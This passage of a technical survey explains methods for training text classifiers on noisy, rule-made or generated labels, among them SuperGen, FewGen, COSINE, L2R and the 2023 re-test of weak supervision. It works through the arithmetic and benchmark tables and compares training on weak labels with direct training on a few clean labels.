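In the late case, the uncorrected average is 0.02 after the first update, 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.056 after the second, and 0.8 × 0.056 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.225 after the third. Dividing the last figure by 1 − 0.8³ gives a corrected average of 0.46, which is below the threshold, so the review stays excluded. A filter that used only the latest prediction would readmit the review, because 0.9 is above the threshold.

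The review left the training set at the first update, so the model must have learned this error from other mislabelled texts. If the model's prediction stays at 0.9, the average passes 0.8 at the eighth update and the review returns to the training set. Averaging therefore only delays the damage, but SuperGen makes just 11 updates, so the delay covers most of the training.

In the early case, the average doesn't help because it contains no correct predictions. The review passes the filter every time, and the penalty then discourages the model from correcting its mistake. The filter can also remove good examples. If the model has already learned that "terrible" means negative, it might give a correctly labelled positive review containing the word only a 0.1 probability of being positive. SuperGen would drop that review, even though it could correct the model. This is a serious weakness for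 rule-made labels, since models can learn the errors in those labels almost from the start.

Predictions on text also have fewer sources of variation to average over than predictions on images. Laine and Aila write that there would be much less reason to trust the inferred labels without dropout and altered images. SuperGen does not alter its texts, so successive predictions probably differ mainly because the model has changed.

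### Results on GLUE

Meng and colleagues tested SuperGen on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. In the table, "prompting" means getting answers from a pretrained model without training it on the task. Scores are F1 for QQP and MRPC, a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100 for CoLA, and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Prompting | SuperGen | No label smoothing | No temporal ensembling | Full set of clean labels |
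|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 83.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither) | 50.8 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 89.8 |
| RTE (follows or not) | 51.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 80.9 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 50.8 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 93.3 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 49.7 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 81.7 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 61.9 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
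| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 2.0 | 32.7 | 9.5 | 23.5 | 62.6 |
| Average | 50.1 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 84.9 |

SuperGen came close to full supervision on sentiment but was well behind on most other tasks. Its average was 2 points higher than that of the best method that used 32 clean examples per class. Part of that lead comes from the classifier, because the competing methods used RoBERTa and SuperGen used a different model. With RoBERTa, SuperGen scored 69.0% on MNLI, while the best competing method scored 70.7%.

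Smoothing and temporal ensembling each added about 4 points on average, but most of the gain from smoothing came from CoLA. Over the other six tasks, smoothing added 1.0 point and temporal ensembling added 3.1. On MNLI, temporal ensembling added 10 points, and removing it raised the standard deviation over five runs from 0.5 to 4.6.

Meng and colleagues do not report separate results for the penalty and the filter. However, SuperGen turns the filter off for CoLA, because half of the training texts there are deliberately ungrammatical. Temporal ensembling still added 9 points, which suggests that the penalty helps on its own, though the CoLA scores varied a lot between runs. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from handling wrong labels. Generated text differs in style and subject from the real test data, and averaging the predictions may help partly by stopping the model from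 fitting those peculiarities.

Selecting texts by their probability mattered about as much as either of the other two parts. When Meng and colleagues picked the same number at random, the average fell to 65.1. Accuracy also dropped slightly when they increased the training set to 10,000 generated texts, probably because the extra texts ranked lower and were of lower quality.

The SuperGen paper also tested CTRL as a labeller of real texts instead of a generator of new ones. CTRL labelled only 38.5% of the MNLI pairs correctly, and a classifier trained on its soft labels for the whole MNLI training set reached 40.8% accuracy, against 72.3% for SuperGen. With this generator at least, writing texts for given labels produced far better training data than labelling existing texts.

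SuperGen has a practical advantage over COSINE because it used nearly the same settings on every task and did not tune them on labelled validation data. Labelled results may still have influenced some choices. For MNLI's neutral class, for instance, Meng and colleagues found that picking texts at random worked better than ranking them.

### When clean examples make generated data unnecessary

Meng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the MNLI classifier on clean examples first and then on the generated data. The generated data helped noticeably with 32 to 64 clean examples per class, no longer helped with 128, and made the classifier worse with 256.

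The benefit disappeared at roughly 384 clean labels in total, or 128 for each of MNLI's three classes. Half of them served as validation data, so the classifier trained on only 64 per class.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the generated texts were not good enough to add anything, since CTRL produced them without using the clean examples. The order of training may also have contributed, because the classifier trained on the generated data last. No later step could correct what it had learned from the wrong labels. Continuous fine-tuning puts the clean labels last, but Meng and colleagues did not report testing that order.

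### FewGen: clean examples for the generator too

*Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Meng, Michalski and colleagues, 2023) followed up the first of these explanations. Its method, FewGen, tunes CTRL on 16 clean examples per class before generating any text, and uses another 16 per class for validation. The tuning trains a small set of additional vectors for each class without changing CTRL's own parameters.

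Ordinary tuning treats every word in an example as equally important, but often only a few words decide the class. The paper's example is "a movie where the ending feels like a cop-out", which becomes positive if "revelation" replaces "cop-out". FewGen therefore gives each token a weight in the tuning loss and learns the weights as follows:

1. It takes a trial step on the weighted loss.
2. It measures how well the tuned generators tell the classes apart. If the negative generator gives "cop-out" a probability of 0.02 and the positive one 0.005, the negative generator's share is 80%. The higher this share, averaged over the tokens of the negative examples, the better.
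3. It adjusts the weights to raise the average share, discards the trial step and takes a real step with the new weights.

Meta Self-Refinement, described in the section on BOND, uses a similar trial step to correct a teacher.

Meng and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the generated labels by comparing them with the predictions of RoBERTa models trained on each task's full set of clean labels. The predictions matched 93.2% of the labels on SST-2, 72.3% on MNLI and 60.1% on QNLI. Without the token weights, the MNLI figure was 69.4%.

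The classifier, again RoBERTa, trains first on the 16 clean examples per class and then on 5,000 generated ones per class, with the same smoothing, penalty and filter as in SuperGen. Starting with clean labels partly addresses the problem of early errors, because the model has already learned something from them when the averaging of its predictions begins. Mixing the clean and generated examples instead lowered accuracy on MNLI from 75.7% to 68.9%, even though each clean example appeared 100 times.

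FewGen averaged 72.8 on the seven tasks, compared with 63.6 for the same classifier trained on the clean examples alone. On QNLI it scored 76.3%, compared with 64.5% for that classifier, despite the poor generated labels. It also beat GPT3Mix, which averaged 69.2 with a generator about 100 times as large. SuperGen, with the same generator and classifier but no clean examples, scored 69.0% on MNLI, so the clean examples added almost 7 points there. They did not improve the results on sentiment, where the generated labels were already good.

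Removing temporal ensembling lowered FewGen's scores by 3.2 points on average, and removing label smoothing lowered them by 0.5. Temporal ensembling, the running average of predictions, was therefore much more useful than label smoothing, which agrees well with SuperGen's results if CoLA is excluded. Every test used 16 clean training examples per class, so it is unknown whether better generated data would still help with 128 or 256.

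### Why the penalty only delays memorisation

SuperGen's penalty has a flaw that Liu and colleagues had already found in 2020. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A KL penalty towards the running average delayed memorisation, and a heavier penalty delayed it longer, but the network still eventually memorised the wrong labels.

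This follows from the gradient, where the penalty contributes λ times the difference between the current prediction and the average, which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose both give the true class of a mislabelled example a probability of 0.9. The wrong label then pushes the prediction down with a strength of 0.9, and the penalty doesn't counteract it until the prediction has begun to fall. With λ = 10, the two terms cancel at a probability of 0.82. But the average also falls towards 0.82, and once it gets there, the terms cancel at about 0.74, and so on.

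SuperGen's filter offsets much of this by removing the example from training while the average still disagrees with the label. Training is also short, so the average has less time to drift.

Liu and colleagues' own method, early-learning regularisation, uses the average differently. It adds this term to the cross-entropy loss:

λ log(1 − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*t*ⱼ)

where *p*ⱼ is the current probability of class *j* and *t*ⱼ is its running average. The term gets smaller as the prediction puts more probability on the class that leads in the average, so it keeps pushing towards that class even when the prediction and the average are equal. The table continues the example with two classes. It gives the gradient on the true class's score, and a negative gradient means that training raises the score.

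| Addition to cross-entropy | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| KL penalty, any weight | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| Early-learning regularisation, λ = 3 | −1.30 | −0.30 |

Early-learning regularisation counteracts both causes of memorisation. Correctly labelled examples keep contributing to the update after the model has fitted them, and mislabelled examples stop moving the model towards their wrong labels or even move it away from them.

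Averaging predictions helps only if the loss uses the average. When Liu and colleagues computed averages during plain cross-entropy training, the averages eventually fit the wrong labels.

Early-learning regularisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 89.2% when 40% of the labels were flipped evenly over the classes, and from 80.1% to 90.1% when they were flipped to particular similar classes. On Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping sites with labels taken from the surrounding text, it raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 72.9%, although a similar share of the labels, about 38.5%, are wrong. The kind of label error may explain only part of this difference, because the datasets differ in other ways too.

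A mistake the model has already learned is more dangerous here than in SuperGen. If the label and the average both favour the wrong class, the "correct label" column applies with the classes swapped, and the model moves towards that class with a force of 1.3 instead of 0.1.

### SELF: dropping the label but keeping the example

*SELF* (Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues, 2019) uses past predictions to decide which labels to trust. In the paper's example, a photograph of a cat is labelled "tiger". Training on other cat pictures moves the prediction towards "cat", and training on the mislabelled photograph moves it back towards "tiger", so the prediction swings between the two. An average over many epochs fluctuates less than the individual predictions.

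SELF trains until validation accuracy stops rising, adds the model's predictions to the average, and keeps only the labels that match the average's most probable class. It then trains on those labels and repeats until a round brings no improvement. Each round rechecks the original labels, so SELF can restore a correct label it removed by mistake.

This test is more lenient than SuperGen's. If the average gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, SELF accepts a label for the first class, while SuperGen drops the example. SELF also discards less data, because it keeps training on photographs whose labels it rejects. For these photographs, the loss only penalizes disagreement between the network and a copy whose parameters are a running average of the network's own.

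| Method | How it uses the average | What happens when the average contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Laine and Aila's original | Penalises departures from it | The label stays |
| SuperGen and FewGen | Penalise departures and require at least 0.8 for the label | The whole example leaves training |
| Early-learning regularisation | Pushes towards its leading class | The label stays, but the push counteracts it |
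| SELF | Requires its leading class to match the label | The label goes and the example stays |

SELF's accuracy held up well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 60% random label noise but fell sharply at 80%. The validation labels were as noisy as the training labels. Using 1,000 clean validation images instead recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the main problem at that noise level was choosing when to stop training.

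Brown and colleagues object to filters of this kind because they keep some wrong labels and discard some correct ones. They instead keep every label and replace cross-entropy with the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the label and *q* lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by *p*^*q*, so labels the model finds improbable have less influence. With *q* = 0.7, a label given a probability of 0.1 produces a gradient of size 0.18 on its logit, instead of 0.9. They also penalize the network for departing from the predictions of a weight-averaged copy of itself. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, the combined method beat the previous best result by 7 points. But if a rule assigns a wrong label that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.95, *p*^*q* is 0.96, and the label keeps nearly all of its influence.

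## The 2023 re-test with and without clean validation labels

Most of the methods described so far use clean labels to choose their settings or to decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu et al., 2023) tested whether such methods still work without clean labels, and whether an engineer who has clean labels should train on them directly instead.

The 2023 re-test compared five methods on eight English datasets from the WRENCH benchmark, using RoBERTa-base and repeating each experiment five times. The methods were plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, BOND, COSINE, and L2R and MLC, which also use clean labels during training. The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset's full validation set, ignoring the weak labels. This beat the weak-label methods in almost every case, sometimes by a large margin.

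### Clean labels in methods said to need none

Yu and colleagues present COSINE as a way to fine-tune "using only weak supervision, without any labeled data". This is true of the training updates, which use only weak labels and pseudo-labels. But COSINE also has a learning rate and five other settings, which Yu and colleagues chose separately for each task by grid search:

| Setting | Range searched | Values chosen |
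|---|---|---|
| Steps of initial training | 10 to 2,000 | 150 to 1,700 |
| Length of self-training | 1,000 to 5,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Steps between pseudo-label updates | 10 to 500 | 15 to 250 |
| Confidence threshold | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Weight of the confidence penalty | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

Trying only three values of each setting and three learning rates would take 729 training runs per task. Engineers usually rank the runs by accuracy on clean validation labels. The datasets had plenty of these, from about 600 examples for TREC to 12,000 for AGNews.

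The validation sets contain 12,000 examples for AGNews and 1,000 for MIT-R. By Yu and colleagues' own estimate, that is about 16 times as many clean labels as ordinary training would need to match COSINE on AGNews, and about 8 times as many on MIT-R.

COSINE was not unusual in using clean validation labels. Zhu and colleagues had themselves described a small clean validation set as "standard practice" in their paper on Meta Self-Refinement.

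### L2R and MLC

L2R and MLC differ from BOND and COSINE in that their inventors state openly that they need clean labels. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, introduced L2R, which gives more weight to training examples that should improve the model's performance on a small clean set. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient *v* of the loss on some clean examples.
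2. It computes the gradient *g*ᵢ of the loss on each weakly labelled example.
3. It gives each example a weight proportional to the dot product *g*ᵢ · *v*, or zero if the product is negative.
4. It scales the weights to add up to one and updates the model with them.

A small training step on example *i* lowers the clean loss by about *g*ᵢ · *v* times the step size, so a positive product means the example should help. If three examples have products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the clean set contains positive reviews with the word "terrible", training on a similar review that the rule has wrongly labelled negative would raise the loss on those reviews. L2R would therefore probably give the mislabelled review no weight, however confident the model was in the wrong label.

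This takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Researchers still study the approach, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) bases its theoretical analysis on the same kind of one-step trial.

L2R can ignore a wrong label but not replace it. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) introduces MLC, which trains a second network to produce a corrected soft label from an example and its weak label. The main model trains on the corrected labels, and the gradient of its resulting loss on clean examples is used to improve the second network. Meta Self-Refinement works similarly, but its teacher labels the text without taking the weak label as input.

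### Model selection with clean, weak or no validation labels

The first experiment compared three ways of choosing settings and a stopping point. One used clean validation labels, and another used validation labels made by the same rules as the training labels. In the third, Zhu and colleagues used no validation data and picked five sets of settings at random. L2R and MLC could not run in this condition.

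Each method's score in the re-test was its relative gain over the weak labels on the test set. For example, if the rules label 60% of test examples correctly and the trained model labels 75% correctly, the relative gain is 25%. If a method has no gain, an engineer might as well use the rules directly.

With clean validation labels, all five methods beat the rules, and COSINE and L2R gained more than plain fine-tuning did. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat the rules, and the selected models were no better than models with random settings.

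Validating on weak labels can lead to choosing a less accurate model. Suppose the rules mislabel 20 of 100 validation reviews. Early in training, a model classifies 90 reviews correctly, including 12 that the rules get wrong, and agrees with 86 of the weak labels. Later, it has learned more of the rules' mistakes, so it classifies only 80 reviews correctly but agrees with 96 of the weak labels. An engineer who validates on weak labels would choose the later model, which is 10 percentage points less accurate.

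Random errors don't cause this problem, because no model can predict which labels in a held-out set are wrong. Toner (2024) found in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that stopping by accuracy on a noisy validation set gives nearly optimal results in many typical settings. Zhu's thesis also concludes that a noisy validation set is enough for feature-independent noise, but that errors made by rules require some clean validation labels.

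Clean labels made much less difference to early stopping on the African headlines and on NoiseBench than in the 2023 re-test. A likely reason is that validation can only select a good model if training produces one, and only the 2023 experiments found an early phase in which the model agreed more with the clean labels than with the wrong ones. The researchers also used the clean labels to choose settings other than the stopping point.

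The condition without validation data may have been unnecessarily harsh. Zhu and colleagues set both of COSINE's training stages to 5,000 steps, because early stopping would normally end them sooner. If they kept these lengths without validation data, the initial stage was about 30 times as long as the 160 steps Yu and colleagues used on IMDB. An engineer without clean labels could choose a short initial stage, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

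Another option is to choose the stopping point using only the training data. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) tracks how much a model's predictions on the training set change from epoch to epoch. Yuan, Feng and Liu found that the changes are usually smallest in the epoch just before the model starts to overfit the wrong labels, so their method, Label Wave, tries to stop there. This could work badly for rule-made errors, which a model may learn along with the task. On IMDB, for example, COSINE's initial training starts to overfit within the first quarter of an epoch, before there are two epochs to compare.

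### How many validation labels are enough

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of clean validation data from 5 to 50 examples per class, or from 50 to 500 sentences for named entity recognition. They still used this data only to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

In most cases, a few clean labels were enough for the methods to beat the rules. The benefit usually levelled off at about 30 labels per class or 200 sentences, but on IMDB every method except L2R continued to improve with more labels. On CoNLL03, most methods were less sensitive to the number of labels.

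Small validation sets are enough to avoid the worst choices. With 60 validation labels and a true accuracy of 80%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to reject a model that has become much worse but too large to choose between two settings that differ by 1 point. With IMDB's full 2,500 labels, the standard error is only 0.8 points.

These results suggest that earlier work didn't need thousands of validation labels. They also strengthen the case for weak-label methods, since 60 clean labels are much easier to get than 2,500. But 60 labels might also be enough to train a classifier.

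### Training on the clean labels instead

In the third experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave COSINE a set of clean labels for validation and trained other RoBERTa models on those clean labels alone. They trained these other models with ordinary fine-tuning and with adapters, LoRA and BitFit, which train only a small number of parameters.

The directly trained models had no validation data. The researchers picked one set of hyperparameters at random from the ranges in the original papers, trained every model for 6,000 steps and used the final version. The training loss usually levelled off within 300 steps, and further training did not reduce accuracy on new text.

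COSINE did better than direct training when there were very few clean labels. Zhu and colleagues put this at fewer than 5 per class, although 5 was the smallest number they tested. As clean labels were added, direct training soon overtook COSINE. The last column of the table shows roughly how many clean labels this took. That number is one measure of the crossover point, where training on clean labels alone matches a method that also uses weak labels.

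| Dataset | Classes | Weakly labelled training examples | Clean validation examples available | Clean labels for direct training to catch up with COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 20 |
| Yelp | 2 | 30,000 | 3,800 | 20 |
| TREC | 6 | 4,965 | 500 | 60 |
| AGNews | 4 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 80 |
| SemEval | 9 | 1,749 | 178 | 90 to 178 |
| ChemProt | 10 | 13,000 | 1,600 | 100 to 200 |
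| CoNLL03 | 4 | 14,000 | 3,200 | 50 sentences |
| OntoNotes | 18 | 115,000 | 5,000 | 400 sentences |

LoRA beat COSINE on IMDB, Yelp and TREC with 10 labels per class. On AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about 1% with 20 labels per class, but adapters beat both. OntoNotes needed the most labels, but 400 labeled sentences are only about 0.3% as many as the weakly labeled sentences COSINE had.

The figure of 80 labels for AGNews is far below the COSINE paper's estimate of 750, partly because the two experiments set different targets. COSINE reached 87.5% in the original paper, where AGNews had 12,000 validation examples, but 84.2% with only 20 validation labels. Direct training with 80 labels therefore had to beat a weaker version of COSINE, although this is the fairer comparison for an engineer who has only 80 clean labels.

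Zhu and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what direct training can do, citing a prompting method that reached 85.9% on AGNews with four labelled examples. That method used GPT-3, which is far larger than RoBERTa-base, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa could do the same.

Direct training works, which contradicts an assumption behind L2R and MLC. Ren and colleagues wrote that training directly on a small validation set would cause severe overfitting, and Zheng and colleagues made a similar argument. Ren and colleagues tested L2R on image classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. RoBERTa learns a great deal about language in pretraining, before it is trained on any labels, which probably explains why so few clean labels are enough.

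### Continuous fine-tuning

Using clean labels only for validation puts COSINE at a disadvantage, because an engineer could also train on them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment with continuous fine-tuning, in which the model first trains on the weak labels, using the clean labels for validation, and then trains on those clean labels for another 6,000 steps.

The second stage usually helped COSINE, L2R and plain fine-tuning, even with only 5 clean labels per class. Plain fine-tuning improved the most, and it then matched or beat COSINE and L2R on all eight datasets, although it needs much less computation.

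The second stage helped L2R less, and made it worse on Yelp and OntoNotes. L2R had already used the clean labels to weight its training examples, so using them again may have added little.

The order of training seems to matter. Continuous fine-tuning, unlike FewGen, trains on the clean examples last, which can correct what the model has learned from the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the clean and weak data, which did considerably worse.

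The weak labels became less useful as the number of clean labels grew. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 sentences for named entity recognition, adding the weak labels improved the score by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the clean labels alone. (SemEval's validation set was too small for this, so the researchers used 20 labels per class there.)

For a two-class task such as IMDB, 50 labels per class means reading 100 reviews. Writing good rules also takes time, and requires someone who understands the task and can code that knowledge. Labelling 100 reviews could well be faster, though this depends on the task, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much work either takes.

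### Why contradicting labels help most

Clean labels can correct a model most effectively when they contradict the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the agreement ratio, the percentage of clean examples whose weak and clean labels match. They kept the number of clean examples fixed and measured accuracy after continuous fine-tuning.

Performance was best when the agreement ratio was around 50% and fell substantially when it was above 70%. Using only contradicting examples also worked fairly well on most datasets, but not on TREC.

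The cross-entropy gradient helps explain this. Suppose a model has learned from the rule that "terrible" means negative, and gives a review containing the word a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the clean label is also negative, the gradient on that class's score has size 0.05, and the update slightly strengthens the keyword's influence. If the clean label is positive, the gradient has size 0.95, 19 times as large, and pushes the model to rely on something other than the keyword.

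But a clean set containing only examples that contradict the rule could teach the model a new mistake. If every clean review containing "terrible" is positive, the model might learn that the word signals a positive review. Including some examples that the rule labels correctly would prevent this, which may be why a roughly even mix of the two worked best.

Engineers still have reason to keep the clean examples that agree with the rules. In a random sample, the agreement ratio roughly equals the accuracy of the weak labels, which is 83% on AGNews. To find 25 contradictions there, an engineer would have to label about 150 articles, and training on all 150 might well work better than training on a balanced set of 50. The test is more useful for explaining why continuous fine-tuning works than for deciding which labels to keep.

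### Limits of the re-test

With a few clean validation labels, methods such as COSINE usually produced classifiers more accurate than the rules. COSINE also beat training directly on the clean labels when there were very few of them, so weak labels can still help when clean ones are scarce. However, these methods depend on clean labels that are often more useful for training, which is a serious problem for methods presented as a way to avoid labelling.

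The evidence against the more complicated methods is strongest for COSINE and L2R, because the researchers did not test BOND or MLC with continuous fine-tuning. They also did not re-test their own Meta Self-Refinement.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Engineers might be able to choose settings without clean labels if they already know something about the data, such as the share of labels that are wrong.
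- All eight datasets are in English, which has strong pretrained models. Direct training on a few labels may work less well in languages without such models, where weak labels could be more valuable.
- The weak labels come mostly from simple rules, and other sources, such as large language models, may give different results.

The second limit could matter a lot in practice, because languages with little text for pretraining are often short of labelled data too. The Hausa and Yorùbá headlines would have been a useful test.

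The results may also depend on how hard the tasks are. Ten labels per class is 20 labels for IMDB, but it would be 1,000 for a task with 100 classes. A later section covers a reply based on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting how many clean labels a method uses for model selection, and how many a model trained only on clean labels would need to match it. If a method uses clean labels, they recommend comparing it with plain fine-tuning on the weak labels followed by fine-tuning on the clean ones.

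## BOXWRENCH: harder tasks and better labelling rules

The text classification tasks in the 2023 re-test have at most ten classes, and most of their text is ordinary news, reviews or questions. Weak labels might be worth more on tasks that are harder to label by hand. Tianyi Zhang (not the Zhang who led WRENCH) and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Stronger Than You Think*. Their benchmark, BOXWRENCH, has tasks with many classes, classes of very uneven size or specialist text.

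### Crossover points on old and new tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using the same clean labels. The first trains a classifier on the clean labels alone. The second trains one on majority-vote weak labels and then on the clean labels, which is the continuous fine-tuning that the 2023 study recommended. The crossover point is where the first classifier performs as well as the second.

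On the older datasets the 2023 findings held up. Fewer than 200 clean labels were enough for direct training to catch up on four of six. Three of the newer tasks gave a different result:

- Banking77 sorts questions to an online bank into 77 kinds of request, and its crossover is above 1,000 labels.
- Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories, and its crossover is also above 1,000.
- Claude9 sorts clauses from terms of service into nine classes, according to whether and how they may be unfair to consumers. Direct training never caught up there. (The name has nothing to do with the AI model Claude.)

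The Banking77 figure is only a lower bound, because direct training was still behind after using all 1,000 examples in the validation set.

It is unclear how much the weak labels helped on Claude9, because the paper's text gives the gap as 5% but its results show a macro-F1 of 0.582 with weak labels and 0.347 without. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The 5% may refer to accuracy, which can hide large differences when one class dominates. If 90% of clauses belonged to one class, a classifier that always chose it would be 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 over nine classes would be only about 0.11.

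### Labels in total and labels per class

The two studies count labels differently, which contributes to their apparent disagreement by a factor of ten or more. *Stronger Than You Think* describes the earlier finding as needing "only 50 ground-truth labels", and Zhang and colleagues repeat the figure on their slides. But Zhu and colleagues drew up to 50 labels *per class*, which is up to 100 labels for IMDB and 3,850 for Banking77.

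| Dataset | Classes | Crossover in BOXWRENCH | Crossover per class | Total at 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | over 1,000 | over 13 | 3,850 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | over 1,000 | over 32 | 1,550 |
| ChemProt, original rules | 10 | about 800 | about 80 | 500 |
| ChemProt, rewritten rules | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 | 500 |

In the 2023 study, direct training usually overtook COSINE at 10 to 20 labels per class. For Banking77 that would be 770 to 1,540 labels, so a crossover above 1,000 is consistent with that finding. For Amazon31 it would be 310 to 620, so the number of classes explains only part of the difference.

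The two studies' real disagreement is over ChemProt, which has only ten classes. Direct training needed 100 to 200 labels to catch up in the 2023 study, but about 800 in BOXWRENCH with the original labelling rules.

Much of this probably comes from the method that direct training was compared with. The 2023 figure is for COSINE, which used the clean labels only for validation. In BOXWRENCH, the competing classifier also trains on the clean labels, so it improves as they are added and is harder for direct training to match. The metric matters too, since the BOXWRENCH figures for ChemProt are based on F1.

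The average number of examples per class can also mislead when the classes are uneven. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about five examples of it. In experiments by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT needed far more than five examples of a class to start predicting it. Weak labels could supply more examples with less hand labelling, provided someone can write a rule for the class.

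### How large the advantage is

The crossover can come late even when weak labels help only slightly, because two curves that are close together can take a long time to meet. On Amazon31, with a quarter of the validation set used as clean labels, the classifier that also used weak labels scored 0.743 and the one without them scored 0.736.

The 2023 study would have called this 0.7-point lead negligible, like the gains it found on most datasets at 50 labels per class. BOXWRENCH counts it as a task where weak labels are still ahead. The studies disagree less about the measurements than about whether such a small gain is worth having, which depends on whether the rules already exist and how much an expert's time costs.

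The BOXWRENCH rules also required clean labels, because their writers worked from 250 labelled examples. An engineer could train on those examples directly, so a comparison should count them among the labels that weak supervision uses. They matter little against a crossover of 1,600, but on the older datasets with crossovers below 200 they would outnumber the labels that direct training needed.

The gains in BOXWRENCH come from training on majority-vote labels and then fine-tuning as usual on clean ones. COSINE, a more complicated method, did not consistently improve on that. BOXWRENCH therefore supports using weak labels but not the methods built to clean them up, and the two studies agree about those methods.

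### Better rules

Zhang and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks understate the value of weak supervision because their labelling rules are poor. They rewrote the rules for ChemProt, which raised label precision from 0.55 to 0.63. The crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600.

That is a big effect for eight more correct labels in every hundred. It means that the weak labels keep some advantage for longer, not that the new rules are equivalent to 800 hand-made labels. ChemProt's validation set has only about 1,600 sentences, so the new crossover is at the limit of what the experiment could measure. Still, rewriting rules addresses the cause of the errors, which a confidence threshold cannot do.

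*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) presents RULECLEANER, a system that automatically changes a set of labelling rules to better fit some correctly labelled examples. The optimisation scales poorly, so the experiments used at most 150 examples. A Snorkel model retrained with the repaired rules labelled eight of nine datasets more accurately, even when the repair used very few examples.

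The repair may need more than 150 labels in practice. Half of each sample consisted of examples that the original system had labelled wrongly, which gives the repair plenty of mistakes to work on. If the system is right 80% of the time, finding 75 mistakes means checking about 375 examples.

### When unlabelled text helps

Rules for a task with many classes tend to leave much of the text unlabelled. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 218 keyword rules for Banking77 in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023), and these covered only 54.5% of the questions. One rule assigns questions containing "my daughter" to the class about age limits. It would miss "Can a 15-year-old open an account?" and mislabel "My daughter sent me money and it hasn't arrived".

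Self-training seems the obvious way to use the questions that no rule matched. COSINE does this, but it also relabels the rest, so its results can't show which of the two helps. Li and colleagues separated three steps:

- dropping weak labels that are probably wrong, judged by the label model's confidence or by the labels of neighbouring examples
- relabelling the remaining examples with the classifier's predictions during training
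- training on the unlabelled examples, by self-training or a similar method.

They tried every combination of the three with RoBERTa and Snorkel's labels. Scores in the table are accuracy, except for Spouse, which uses F1.

| Dataset | Covered by rules | Plain fine-tuning | Dropping and relabelling | All three steps | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.6% | 87.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
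| Yelp | 82.8% | 92.5 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| YouTube | 87.7% | 94.8 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| AGNews | 69.1% | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| TREC | 95.1% | 64.6 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 96.6 |
| ChemProt | 85.6% | 57.2 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 89.4 |
| Spouse | 25.8% | 21.5 | 23.6 | 53.1 | – |

Excluding the Spouse dataset, dropping and relabelling gave 90% of the average gain without any unlabelled text. On Spouse, where the labelling rules cover only a quarter of the sentences, nearly all of the gain came from the unlabelled text.

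The simplest explanation is that the unlabelled text on the other six tasks adds little useful information for training the classifier. Li and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on clean labels, first for the whole training set and then for only the examples that the rules cover. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points on each of the six tasks. The main problem on these tasks is wrong labels, which adding more text does not correct.

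They then removed rules to lower the coverage. When the rules covered less than about 35% of the text, training on the unlabelled examples was consistently worth trying, and it improved scores by as much as 16 points over dropping and relabelling. It still made no clear difference on IMDB, Yelp and AGNews. A classifier trained on clean labels for 10% to 20% of the texts in those datasets came within about 2 points of one trained on all of them.

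The missing text matters mainly when the covered text is unusual. Li and colleagues compared the covered examples with a random sample of the same size, using clean labels for both. The random sample gave much better results on Banking77, SemEval and MASSIVE18, a set of requests to voice assistants in 18 classes. For example, labelling more questions that contain "my daughter" teaches a classifier little about the other ways people ask about age limits. Self-training can add those other questions to the training data if the model detects what they have in common with the ones it has already trained on.

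Li and colleagues chose which rules to keep based on the rules' true accuracy, which an engineer would not know in practice. They also tuned every method on clean validation labels, so the main objection from the 2023 re-test applies to these results too.

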